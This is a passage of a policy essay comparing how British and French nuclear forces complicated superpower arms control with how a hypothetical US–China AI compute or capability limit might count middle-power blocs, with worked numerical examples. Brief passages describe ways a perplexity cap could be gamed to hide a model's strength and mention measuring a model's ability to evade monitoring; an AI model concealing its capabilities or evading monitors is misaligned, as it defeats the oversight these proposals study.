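Macron also ordered an increase in the number of French warheads, which CSIS describes as the first since 1992, but did not say how large it would be. He announced that French nuclear aircraft could deploy temporarily in other countries, and France and Germany said they would set up a group to coordinate doctrine and exercises. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of a parliamentary hearing, France needs the extra warheads to deter a possible combination of adversaries.

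That is close to the old Soviet argument for equal security, since France is now counting its potential enemies together, but France is not asking to match them. According to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity*, the arsenal must be able to inflict unacceptable damage on any state that threatens France's vital interests, and its size does not depend on how many weapons other countries have. This principle allows France to keep a small force, but it also gives France little reason to cut when Russia and the United States do.

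Britain had already made room for growth in 2021, when it raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads after previously planning to come down to 180. Reaching the new ceiling would take 35 more warheads than Britain is currently estimated to have, and would raise the two countries' combined total as a share of 1,550 by about two percentage points. In 2025 Britain also decided to buy American F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements, under which allied aircraft can carry American bombs. But it has rejected a second delivery system of its own, and reaffirmed in January 2026 that submarines were enough.

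Russian officials have used these plans to support their demand. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's representative in Geneva, accused both countries in September 2026 of an opaque build-up (Колиниченко 2026, *Гатилов*). Meshkov said that British and French arsenals had been growing while Russia and the United States reduced theirs. This is wrong for most of the period since the Cold War, at least about France, where the increase follows more than three decades of reduction or stability. Moscow does not need the claim, because the cuts in the large arsenals would have raised the British and French share nearly sixfold even if the two countries' numbers had stayed the same.

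Neither Britain nor France accepts that this obliges it to negotiate. In *Expiry of the New START Treaty* (2026), the French Foreign Ministry blamed Russia for the treaty's end and supported arms control between the nuclear states "with the largest arsenals", which do not include France. It was willing to discuss doctrines and ways to reduce risk in the P5, a forum of the five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. RUSI calls British and French reductions a "non-starter" until Russia, and by extension the United States, is ready to cut. Zubenko finds that Britain and France are more interested in reducing risks and, in the long run, in limiting Russian conventional and dual-use weapons.

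These answers resemble those of 1983, although the superpowers have since made much of the reduction that Britain and France asked for then. The fall from 8,800 missile warheads to 1,550 deployed warheads is 82 per cent, though the figures are not strictly comparable. But Thatcher's offer also depended on Soviet missile defences and a reduced threat. With Russia at war in Ukraine, London can reasonably say that the threat has not fallen in the way she meant.

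The argument about independence has also become more complicated. In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, Britain and France said their nuclear forces were independent "but can be coordinated", and a joint steering group first met that December. This coordination gives Moscow more reason to treat the two forces as one. But Britain and France are moving closer partly because they doubt that the United States would defend Europe, which makes it less reasonable to subtract their weapons from an American allowance. A Russian planner would probably count them anyway, since he could not be sure the Western powers would act separately.

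### Washington's own third country

The United States now has a similar complaint about China. The day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that a new agreement would have to address the growth of China's stockpile as well as all Russian nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). American intelligence agencies expect China to have 1,500 warheads by 2035, almost three times the present British and French total combined.

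China has refused three-way reductions since 2020, saying that the United States and Russia should first cut their much larger arsenals. Britain and France have given the same answer for more than forty years. If the American forecast is right, China will find it harder to rely on the small size of its arsenal, but for now the United States is asking China to accept an argument that the United States has always rejected on behalf of its allies. The United States also has less ground to object in principle when Russia says that a third country's weapons affect how many Russia needs.

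The two demands could make equal limits impossible. Suppose Russia (R) wanted to match the United States, Britain and France together (A + B), and the United States wanted to match Russia and China together (R + C):

R = A + B and A = R + C, so B + C = 0

Both could be satisfied only if Britain, France and China had no nuclear weapons. Washington has not formally asked for as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Trump said in January 2026 that he would make a deal with Russia without China. RUSI nevertheless argues that the United States has to plan for two large opponents at once, while each of them compares American forces only with its own. Any American increase meant to counter China would look to Russia like an attempt to get ahead.

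Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In their declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but they gave no date for it, set no limits on their weapons and did not mention Britain or France. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that they announced no arms control talks and that Putin acknowledged the declaration's modest aims.

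### Would talks start without the demand?

Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, was asked the next day whether negotiations would follow. He said the summit might become a starting point, but there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue, with the United States alone or with China as well. In РИА Новости's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026), he does not blame the British and French arsenals. Коммерсантъ's *Рябков* (2026) adds that he thought it rash to treat stability as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapon were appearing.

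Moscow has other objections, among which RUSI emphasises American missile defences and accurate conventional missiles that could destroy targets once threatened only by nuclear weapons. Washington wants limits on new Russian systems that New START did not cover, such as a nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile. Even if Britain and France agreed to let others count their warheads, Moscow and Washington would still have to settle these issues, and Washington would still want something from China.

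There is also little sign that the demand has stopped the two sides from doing anything they were otherwise ready to do. Russia kept to the New START limits after raising the demand in 2023 and offered in 2025 to extend them, but Trump declined. Putin said on 1 October 2026 that he was not against talks on strategic weapons but had received no answer to Russia's proposals, according to Ведомости's *Путин* (2026). His account is self-serving, since Russia refused an American offer in 2023, but it does not suggest that he was waiting for Britain and France.

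The demand would matter more if the other disputes eased and the two countries began to negotiate lower limits. Gorbachev could give it up in 1986, when Britain and France had about 4 warheads for every 100 on American missiles. A Russian president who gave it up at the level Obama proposed would be leaving out about 50 British and French warheads for every 100 on American missiles.

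## What a US–China AI limit would count, and what middle powers have

The Shenzhen summit of November 2026 produced no limits on nuclear weapons or AI. No binding agreement between the United States and China restricts the AI either country may build. Ideas for limits have come mostly from American AI companies and researchers, who are usually thinking of rules for companies, not a treaty with China. They disagree about the unit of account, meaning what a limit would count.

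### Where the talks stand

Xi Jinping spent three days in Washington in late September 2026. The US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the two leaders' agreed term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. It was to cover the technology's risks and benefits, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

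Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the Washington summit had brought "no specific new AI developments". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump meant to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", with the Department of Justice as the main safeguard. Xi called for AI to stay "under human control".

Trump and Xi took much the same positions in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi again asked for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Reuters reported that Trump also said the two had agreed that AI guardrails were good. That commits neither of them to much, since a guardrail could be anything from a safety test to a ceiling on computing power.

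Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, considers enforceable limits currently politically untenable for both countries. Washington sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them itself. Beijing cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential training processes or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Chatham House thinks a durable system may emerge only in response to a crisis.

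Some Americans want to go further than their government. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland thinks that making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

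### Compute and chips

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. The total is the training compute:

training compute = number of chips × calculations per chip per second × seconds of use

A limit on training compute would cap the size of any single training run, while a limit on chips would cap how many chips a country could own. If 100,000 chips take 30 days to train a model, 25,000 of the same chips can do it in 120 days. A country with a quarter of the chips could therefore still reach the compute limit, but more slowly.

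Chips are easier to find than calculations because they are physical objects made by a few suppliers. Chatham House notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC is the largest contract manufacturer. But newer chips do more work than older ones, so a treaty would need a standard measure of performance, much as nuclear negotiators had to choose whether to count launchers or warheads. An inspector who counted the chips in a building would also not know whether they were being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

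Neither ceiling would hold back capability indefinitely, because better methods produce stronger models from the same compute. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the compute companies devote to AI research and development. This would also restrict the experiments they use to find better methods, though a company could quickly move its chips back to research if the cap ended. Outsiders would need to know how companies divide their compute. Anthropic proposed tracking this publicly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with how much AI research AI itself performs and how well people oversee AI agents.

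### Capability

A limit could instead apply to what a model can do, whatever equipment produced it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They proposed that companies agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They suggested a measure from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who earlier that month had proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements.

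Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is:

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

A lower score means better prediction. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what those capabilities will be. When the score is calculated with natural logarithms and averaged over tokens, a model in this range typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one half. Pachocki wants developers to promise not to go below an agreed score until they have met a specific goal in understanding and monitoring AI.

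Different companies' scores are hard to compare because the companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well and the negative logarithms add up to 91 for each. If one model splits the passage into 130 tokens, it scores 0.70. If the other splits it into 182, it scores 0.50 and looks much more advanced. Dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

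Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised more serious objections on 4 December. In pretraining, the first main stage of training, a model learns to predict text. In the second, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and receives feedback on the results. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss depends only on pretraining, so it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

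OpenAI's models show how large those gains can be. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argued that companies could game the measure with almost no downside by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. A cap on pretraining alone would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Kaplan suggested also tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

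Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but researchers at the AI Futures Project had made similar points two days earlier. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any word containing that letter. Auditors would notice such a crude trick, but they might struggle to distinguish subtler versions from legitimate changes in training.

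Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they expect the companies to improve the standard over time. Auditors would have to examine the training methods and datasets to catch cheating. A government could require companies in its own country to allow this access, but between the United States and China it would be close to the kind of inspection that Chatham House says Beijing cannot accept.

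### Waiting time

Amodei's proposal, published the same day as Altman and Brockman's, would restrict how soon a company could use a new model to build the next one. AI already does part of the work of AI research, so each stronger model could help produce its successor faster. Under the American legislation Amodei outlined, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

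If companies had to wait 60 days before using each new model to help develop the next, they could complete at most six such rounds a year, or four with a 90-day wait. The actual number would be lower because training also takes time. Companies could keep doing research with their older models during the wait.

The wait would probably delay the most powerful systems by months. Lifland models a wait that starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. In that case, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two months later than otherwise, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about three and a half to five months later. Lifland describes both estimates as highly uncertain and recommends a longer wait.

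Anthropic has promised to observe a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland expects that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would cause delays of about two and four weeks. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thought the offer hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

A limit based on time is simpler than one based on perplexity scores, but somebody still has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable and then check what its developer does with it. Neither satellite images nor tests of the finished model can show how the developer uses it. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside the companies, with roughly the access of an employee. That may work for American laboratories, but a treaty would have to provide similar access in China.

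### What middle powers have

No group of middle powers is jointly building a model to compete with the best American and Chinese ones. Middle powers do have national projects, some shared European computing programmes and strong positions in parts of the chip industry. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American policy institute Brookings, is the fullest proposal for combining these efforts and strengths, and even it rules out matching either superpower in every part of AI.

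American companies are spending far more. Private AI investment in the United States was about $286 billion in 2025, according to Stanford University figures cited by Brookings. The Chinese figure was $12.4 billion, but it leaves out much state-directed funding. Chatham House puts Chinese AI investment that year at $98 billion. In 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings, much of it for AI.

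The European Union's main answer is a plan for "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven of them. It offered up to €10 billion of public money, about half from the EU budget and half from member states, and hoped to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The total of €30 billion is about $35 billion:

35 ÷ 700 = 5 per cent

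Even if Europe spent all of this in one year, the total would equal about a twentieth of the five American companies' spending in 2026. Brookings notes that the public commitment has shrunk since the EU announced the programme in February 2025. It sees a deeper problem in member states' rivalry over who hosts and pays for the computing centres, which slows projects.

Japan's largest joint project, Noetra, has investment from 44 companies and organisations and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips to develop AI for robots and industry. South Korea supports several groups of companies competing to build Korean models. The South Korean government, citing a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, says the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight. Brookings finds this impressive for the money spent but says Korean models do not match the best American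 and Chinese ones.

France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, both with substantial government backing. Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers. Britain produced DeepMind, one of the leading AI laboratories, but Google bought it in 2014. Britain now has a Sovereign AI unit that invests in start-ups (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*).

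Middle powers are stronger in the equipment and materials that everyone needs. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the American industry with chip-making machines, optics, wafers and fast memory. Liu reports that Germany and South Korea purified about 69 per cent of the silicon for China. These positions give them bargaining power even if their models are weaker, although Brookings advises against using them as threats.

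Existing cooperation is mostly European. The EU jointly funds supercomputers and research, and Chatham House mentions interest in a shared company that would build AI models, like Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to go further and share large training runs, computing centres and some datasets. Governments and companies would then build their own products on the results. Brookings estimates that a credible effort focused on industry and robotics would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and that the likeliest European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. Liu favours small coalitions in which each country contributes what it does best.

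Governments have recent reasons to want an alternative to American suppliers. In June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

But Washington might object to a separate bloc. Japan, South Korea and the EU have all joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. A draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, said that countries could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. Its immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, though Brookings thinks the wording could also cover an independent effort by American allies. It is unclear whether the department ever sent the letter. Chinese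 companies also make it harder to justify spending billions on another model, because they give away models close to the best available.

### Whose compute is it?

A national total also depends on how a treaty counts computing power that one country hosts, another owns and a third uses. EU countries rely overwhelmingly on American cloud companies, and Japan uses them too. The United Arab Emirates was the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme. Liu notes that American law can apply to data on American-owned servers abroad. Counting all the chips on a country's territory would therefore overstate what its government controls.

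Even a locally owned project can be exposed to American jurisdiction. Brookings points out that Noetra, a Japanese project, is exposed because it uses Nvidia chips. Washington could attach conditions to the chips' sale or use.

Chinese laboratories have also rented Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which let them use the chips without importing them into China. Washington can regulate who uses chips as well as where they go. Brookings lists tighter end-use requirements in cloud contracts among the ways Washington might respond to an independent middle-power effort.

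Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Japan with 100,000 chips. It rents 40,000 to a Chinese laboratory and 60,000 to Japanese companies. The totals depend entirely on the counting rule:

| Count chips by | United States | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Owner | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| User | 0 | 40,000 | 60,000 |

If a US–China treaty counted only chips on the two countries' territory, it would cover none of these. If it counted both the chips a country's companies owned and those they rented, the Chinese laboratory's 40,000 would appear in both countries' totals.

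## Would a middle-power AI bloc obstruct US–China limits?

Both a US–China treaty and a middle-power bloc are still hypothetical. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The middle powers have made a small start on pooling compute, with Canada joining Europe's network of supercomputers, according to TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026).

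Writers on AI policy have partly answered whether a larger bloc would obstruct a treaty. The rest has to be inferred, mainly from the Soviet case.

### The case that it would

If the bloc sided with the United States, China could make the same complaint as the Soviet Union, because even under equal US–China caps it would face the bloc's compute on top of the American total. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to slow down on terms that keep it permanently in second place. Beijing could therefore ask for a higher cap of its own or a lower American one, though this is an inference from Soviet behaviour, not from a Chinese statement. If it did ask, Washington would probably refuse for the reasons it gave in 1974 and 1983. China might even have a better case than Moscow had, because American companies own much of the computing equipment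 in allied countries and can run their models on it, whereas an American president could not fire a British missile.

An independent bloc would cause a different problem, since it could overtake the United States and China while a cap held them back. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think an agreement between the two countries without global enforcement would fail in the same way, because the next closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. A government that expected this might see little point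 in signing.

In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht describes the same difficulty among companies, saying that if even one major developer refuses to slow down, almost as much risk remains. Some AI safety advocates seem to apply this reasoning to countries. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* says they have hesitated to support more computing power and advanced models in Europe because these might create "another party to the AI race". Leicht thinks this is a bad reason, and that advocates who act on it lose influence with governments that care about their national interests.

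### The case that it would not

Many people who study the middle powers doubt that they could become a serious rival. Forethought, a research organisation, advises them against developing their own frontier AI (models as capable as the best) because catching up with the United States seems very hard. It suggests they instead gain leverage by building factories, robots and semiconductors, and by keeping nuclear forces able to retaliate. Britain and France are the only likely members of a bloc with such forces, so under this advice AI would give both countries another reason not to reduce their arsenals.

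The members would also have to work together. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a "third stack", an alternative to American and Chinese systems using open models and varied hardware. It would be viable only if the middle powers agreed on common standards and pooled their purchasing power. Brookings recommends that a bloc concentrate on places such as hospitals, electricity grids and ports, where who controls a system can matter more than how capable the model is, instead of competing at the frontier. Such a bloc would hardly affect a treaty on frontier models.

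Even a more ambitious bloc would need American chips, so Washington could slow its growth by selling it fewer. The United States never had that much control over the French nuclear force. But this control would also weaken the old American argument that Washington had no authority over its allies' forces. If Washington decided how many chips the bloc could buy, Beijing could hold Washington responsible for the bloc's size.

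Scher and colleagues, whose two-year estimate supports the opposite case, do not expect third countries to defeat a well-enforced treaty. They think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and could sanction those that held out. The two countries would start as the only members of the governing council, though others with particular leverage could join. In the Cold War, Britain and France could count on American protection against Soviet demands. A bloc aligned with the United States might have similar protection, since it is hard to imagine Washington sanctioning Japan to satisfy Beijing, but an independent bloc that both superpowers wanted to restrain would not.

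The SALT negotiators also showed that two powers can sign a limit without agreeing whether third countries count, if the ceilings are high enough or they postpone the question. At present, other obstacles would probably stop an AI treaty before disagreement over third countries did. Leicht and Singer point out that the science of checking compliance is still young, and that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Singer thinks Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

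### The case that it could help

The United States and China may find it easier to trust a third country's inspectors than each other's. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that nobody can fully explain how a modern AI model reaches its answers, even if they can see all of its internal numbers. Oversight therefore has to rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules, which gives influence to whoever runs them. Tran thinks middle powers with technical skill and good relations with both sides could do this work, and studies South Korea, Singapore and India as examples.

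Some countries would make better treaty inspectors than others. South Korea is an American ally and belongs to Pax Silica, so Beijing might not regard it as neutral. A bloc building its own frontier models would be even less suitable, because its inspectors would see a competitor's secrets. The best inspectors would come from a country with strong technical expertise and no rival programme, which suggests Singapore rather than a bloc led by France, Japan and South Korea.

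The middle powers would be harder to replace in counting chips. Scher and colleagues want the treaty's members to find existing AI chips and track new ones as factories make them. They would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. The superpowers never needed British or French help to count each other's missiles, but several of the few companies that make chips and chip-making equipment are Dutch, Japanese or South Korean, so their sales records could help show how many chips the world was producing.

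Middle powers could also try to force a slowdown by withholding equipment. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, suggests that countries left behind by AI might be tempted to restrict exports of ASML's chip-making machines, but calls this a desperation move that might not serve Dutch or European economic interests. Such restrictions would also invite retaliation. Brookings notes that American export rules already cover some chip-making equipment built abroad with American technology. Middle powers could probably do more to enforce a limit both superpowers wanted than to impose one on them.

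A bloc could also promise to respect a US–China limit without joining the treaty, much as Kohl did over West Germany's missiles in 1987. Most of its likely members depend on American protection, as West Germany did, and might make such a promise in return for guaranteed access to American models. They would want a firm guarantee. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that Washington's order to bar foreign users came less than two weeks after Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos for institutions in fifteen partner countries.

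### Which side would the bloc be on?

Moscow knew where British and French missiles were aimed, but a computing centre in Germany has no comparable target. China would have to judge the bloc by its alliances and by how much access the United States had to the bloc's models and chips.

Those ties may depend on what the superpowers do. According to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), if Washington and Beijing kept their best models for trusted partners, middle powers would have to choose a patron and prove that they could protect its secrets, much as NATO allies do with nuclear technology. If the superpowers instead sold AI freely, like oil, middle powers might be able to deal with both. China would have good reason to count the bloc if access were restricted, but much less if AI were sold freely.

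The nuclear comparison fits least well if the middle powers form a bloc to escape American control. Each step towards independence would weaken China's argument that the bloc's compute belongs on the American side, but it would also make the bloc harder for Washington to restrain. The bloc might not stay closer to Washington than to Beijing. Leicht warns in *The Awareness Gap* that countries without enough computing power of their own might accept Chinese infrastructure and become dependent on it. If that happened, Washington could ask for the bloc's compute to be counted on China's side.

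### How large is it?

American companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in October 2025, China 15 per cent and Europe 5 per cent. These figures come from *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI website that favours a multinational project. Whether Europe's share is large enough to matter depends on where the treaty sets its cap:

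Cap at the American level: 5 ÷ 75 = 7 per cent

Cap at the Chinese level: 5 ÷ 15 = 33 per cent

By coincidence, these figures match British and French nuclear forces as a share of the Soviet missile total in the early 1980s and of the New START warhead limit now.

If the cap were set at the American level, China could expand its compute fivefold and would hardly need an allowance for Europe. Europe would matter much more if the cap were set at the Chinese level, because American companies would have to give up four-fifths of their compute. Adding Japan, South Korea and Canada would make the bloc only slightly larger. The American, Chinese and European shares leave about 5 per cent for the rest of the world, so even a bloc of Europe and all those other countries would have about 10 per cent.

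### A cap of 100 and a bloc at 10

An invented example shows how the possible rules would work. Suppose a treaty caps the United States and China at 100 units of compute each, and both have reached the cap. A bloc aligned with the United States has 10 units and has not signed. The two governments could choose among five rules:

- Exclusion: the treaty ignores the bloc.
- Open compensation: China's cap rises by the size of the bloc.
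- Joint Western ceiling: the United States and the bloc share a cap of 100.
- Headroom: both caps rise to 120, whatever the bloc does.
- Trigger clause: the treaty ignores the bloc until it reaches 30 units, when the two governments must renegotiate.

| Rule | US cap, bloc at 10 | Chinese cap, bloc at 10 | US cap, bloc at 30 | Chinese cap, bloc at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
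| Open compensation | 100 | 110 | 100 | 130 |
| Joint Western ceiling | 90 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Headroom | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Trigger clause | 100 | 100 | Renegotiated | Renegotiated |

Under exclusion, China has 100 units and faces 110. Compensation and the joint ceiling both remove that gap, but they leave the United States with less than China, and Congress would dislike that as much as it disliked the lower US limits in 1972. The joint ceiling would also lower the US limit by one unit for every unit the bloc added, so Washington would have a strong reason to stop selling chips to the bloc.

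Setting the limit at 120 units each, instead of 100, would let China match the bloc's 10 units without either government admitting that the bloc counts. China would still have room for 10 more. But if the United States also built up to 120, it and the bloc would again have 10 units more than China. The higher limit would also let the two powers own 240 units between them instead of 200. That kind of headroom was acceptable in SALT, where both sides already had far more weapons than they needed to destroy each other. It would be less acceptable in a treaty meant to keep AI below a dangerous level.

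The trigger clause resembles Semenov's 1972 claim to extra submarines, except that Washington would have agreed to the clause. It postpones the argument but guarantees that the argument will come if the bloc keeps growing.

### How fast could it grow?

Now suppose that the bloc triples its compute every year, which is also an invented figure. It reaches the cap of 100 after t years:

10 × 3ᵗ = 100, so t = ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

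By then open compensation would entitle China to 200 units, and the joint ceiling would leave the United States with none. The extra 20 units of headroom would last only about seven and a half months, until the bloc had 20 units. The trigger clause would take effect after exactly a year, and the governments would then have about 13 months to agree on something else before the bloc caught up.

The British and French plans of the 1980s were far slower, increasing warheads by about 10 per cent a year over roughly fifteen years. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes more than twenty years. Computing power can grow faster because a single project can add a large amount. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, according to the OECD article, and each of the EU's planned gigafactories would have more than 100,000. But the bloc would have to fund several such projects and persuade Washington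 to allow the chip sales, so it might well fall short of tripling its computing power every year.

The length of the limit matters as much as the rate of growth. During a single 90-day wait of the kind Amodei proposes, the bloc in the example would grow from 10 units to 13, an increase the superpowers could ignore. During a five-year freeze like SALT I, it would reach 2,430 units if it kept growing at the same rate.

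If the bloc were independent, the United States and China could offer it the same cap of 100. It would give up nothing for the first two years, whereas the freeze Gorbachev proposed in 1986 offered Britain and France no such room to grow. The superpowers might still hesitate to let a third party equal them. If the bloc actually sided with the United States, China would eventually have 100 units against their combined 200.

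### Selling chips and copying models

The Soviet Union could see American missiles reaching Britain and had years of warning. A trained AI model is a computer file that someone can copy in much less time. A developer can also imitate a model without the file by training a weaker model on the stronger one's answers, a method called distillation. A promise not to transfer models would therefore have to restrict who could use them as well as who could own them.

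China would find it awkward to ask the United States not to share AI models with its allies while Chinese companies give away models close to the best available, which help those allies as much as anyone. A ban on transferring chips would be easier to enforce, but it would stop most of the bloc's growth. Washington might ask for an exemption for existing customers, as it did in START for Trident missile sales to Britain. With AI chips, such an exemption could allow most of the transfers that worried China.

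Allies can share computing power without any transfer. An American laboratory whose own chips had reached the cap of 100 units could rent the bloc's 10 and use 110. Developers may also learn to spread one project over several countries. The OECD article describes work by France's national supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol on methods that let national centres train models together while each keeps control of its data. A treaty would need a non-circumvention clause that covered the use of foreign computers, and inspectors would have to check who was using them.

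### When allied totals do not add up

British and American warheads could destroy different targets, so Soviet planners had good reason to add them together. The same is true of chips if the treaty limits how many each side owns, but not necessarily of what the models can do. If the best American model scores 100 on some test and the bloc's best scores 10, the alliance does not have a model that scores 110:

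Chips: West = United States + bloc

Best model: West = the better of the two

Under a limit on capability, China would have little reason to object to a US-aligned bloc whose models were less capable than those of the United States. The OECD article compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. Allies with more chips can run more copies of a model, which would matter if each copy was doing military or scientific work. But the extra copies would not raise the bloc's capability unless they helped to develop the next model.

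Some limits would apply to each training run, however few chips a country owned. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any run of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². If each of Jupiter's 24,000 chips performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, which is plausible for its generation, the whole machine could reach the prohibited level in little more than a day:

10²⁴ ÷ (24,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 104,000 seconds, or 29 hours

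Under this kind of limit, giving China a higher allowance to offset the bloc would make no sense. Any country with a single large supercomputer could break the limit, so the treaty would have to include all such countries or find another way to stop them.

Because better methods would gradually weaken this limit too, Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research. That would make the middle powers more important than their share of chips suggests. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, the OECD article counts 87 who come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Many of them may work for American companies, but some could continue the restricted research in their own countries if their governments stayed outside the treaty.

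### A rival at the frontier

In the Cold War, a limit on American missiles was useful to Moscow even though Britain and France had 162 of their own, because the Soviet Union would still face fewer missiles than without a treaty. But a US–China limit on the pace of AI could lose most of its value if even one developer outside it reached the frontier. The United States and China would then have slowed down without preventing the systems they feared.

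Such a limit might also help the bloc catch up. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy call the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". If the gap is small, the bloc may be able to reach the frontier by copying, and so may many other countries. If it is large, the bloc is less of a threat to the treaty, but its members have more to lose when Washington cuts off their access, which gives them more reason to build their own frontier model.

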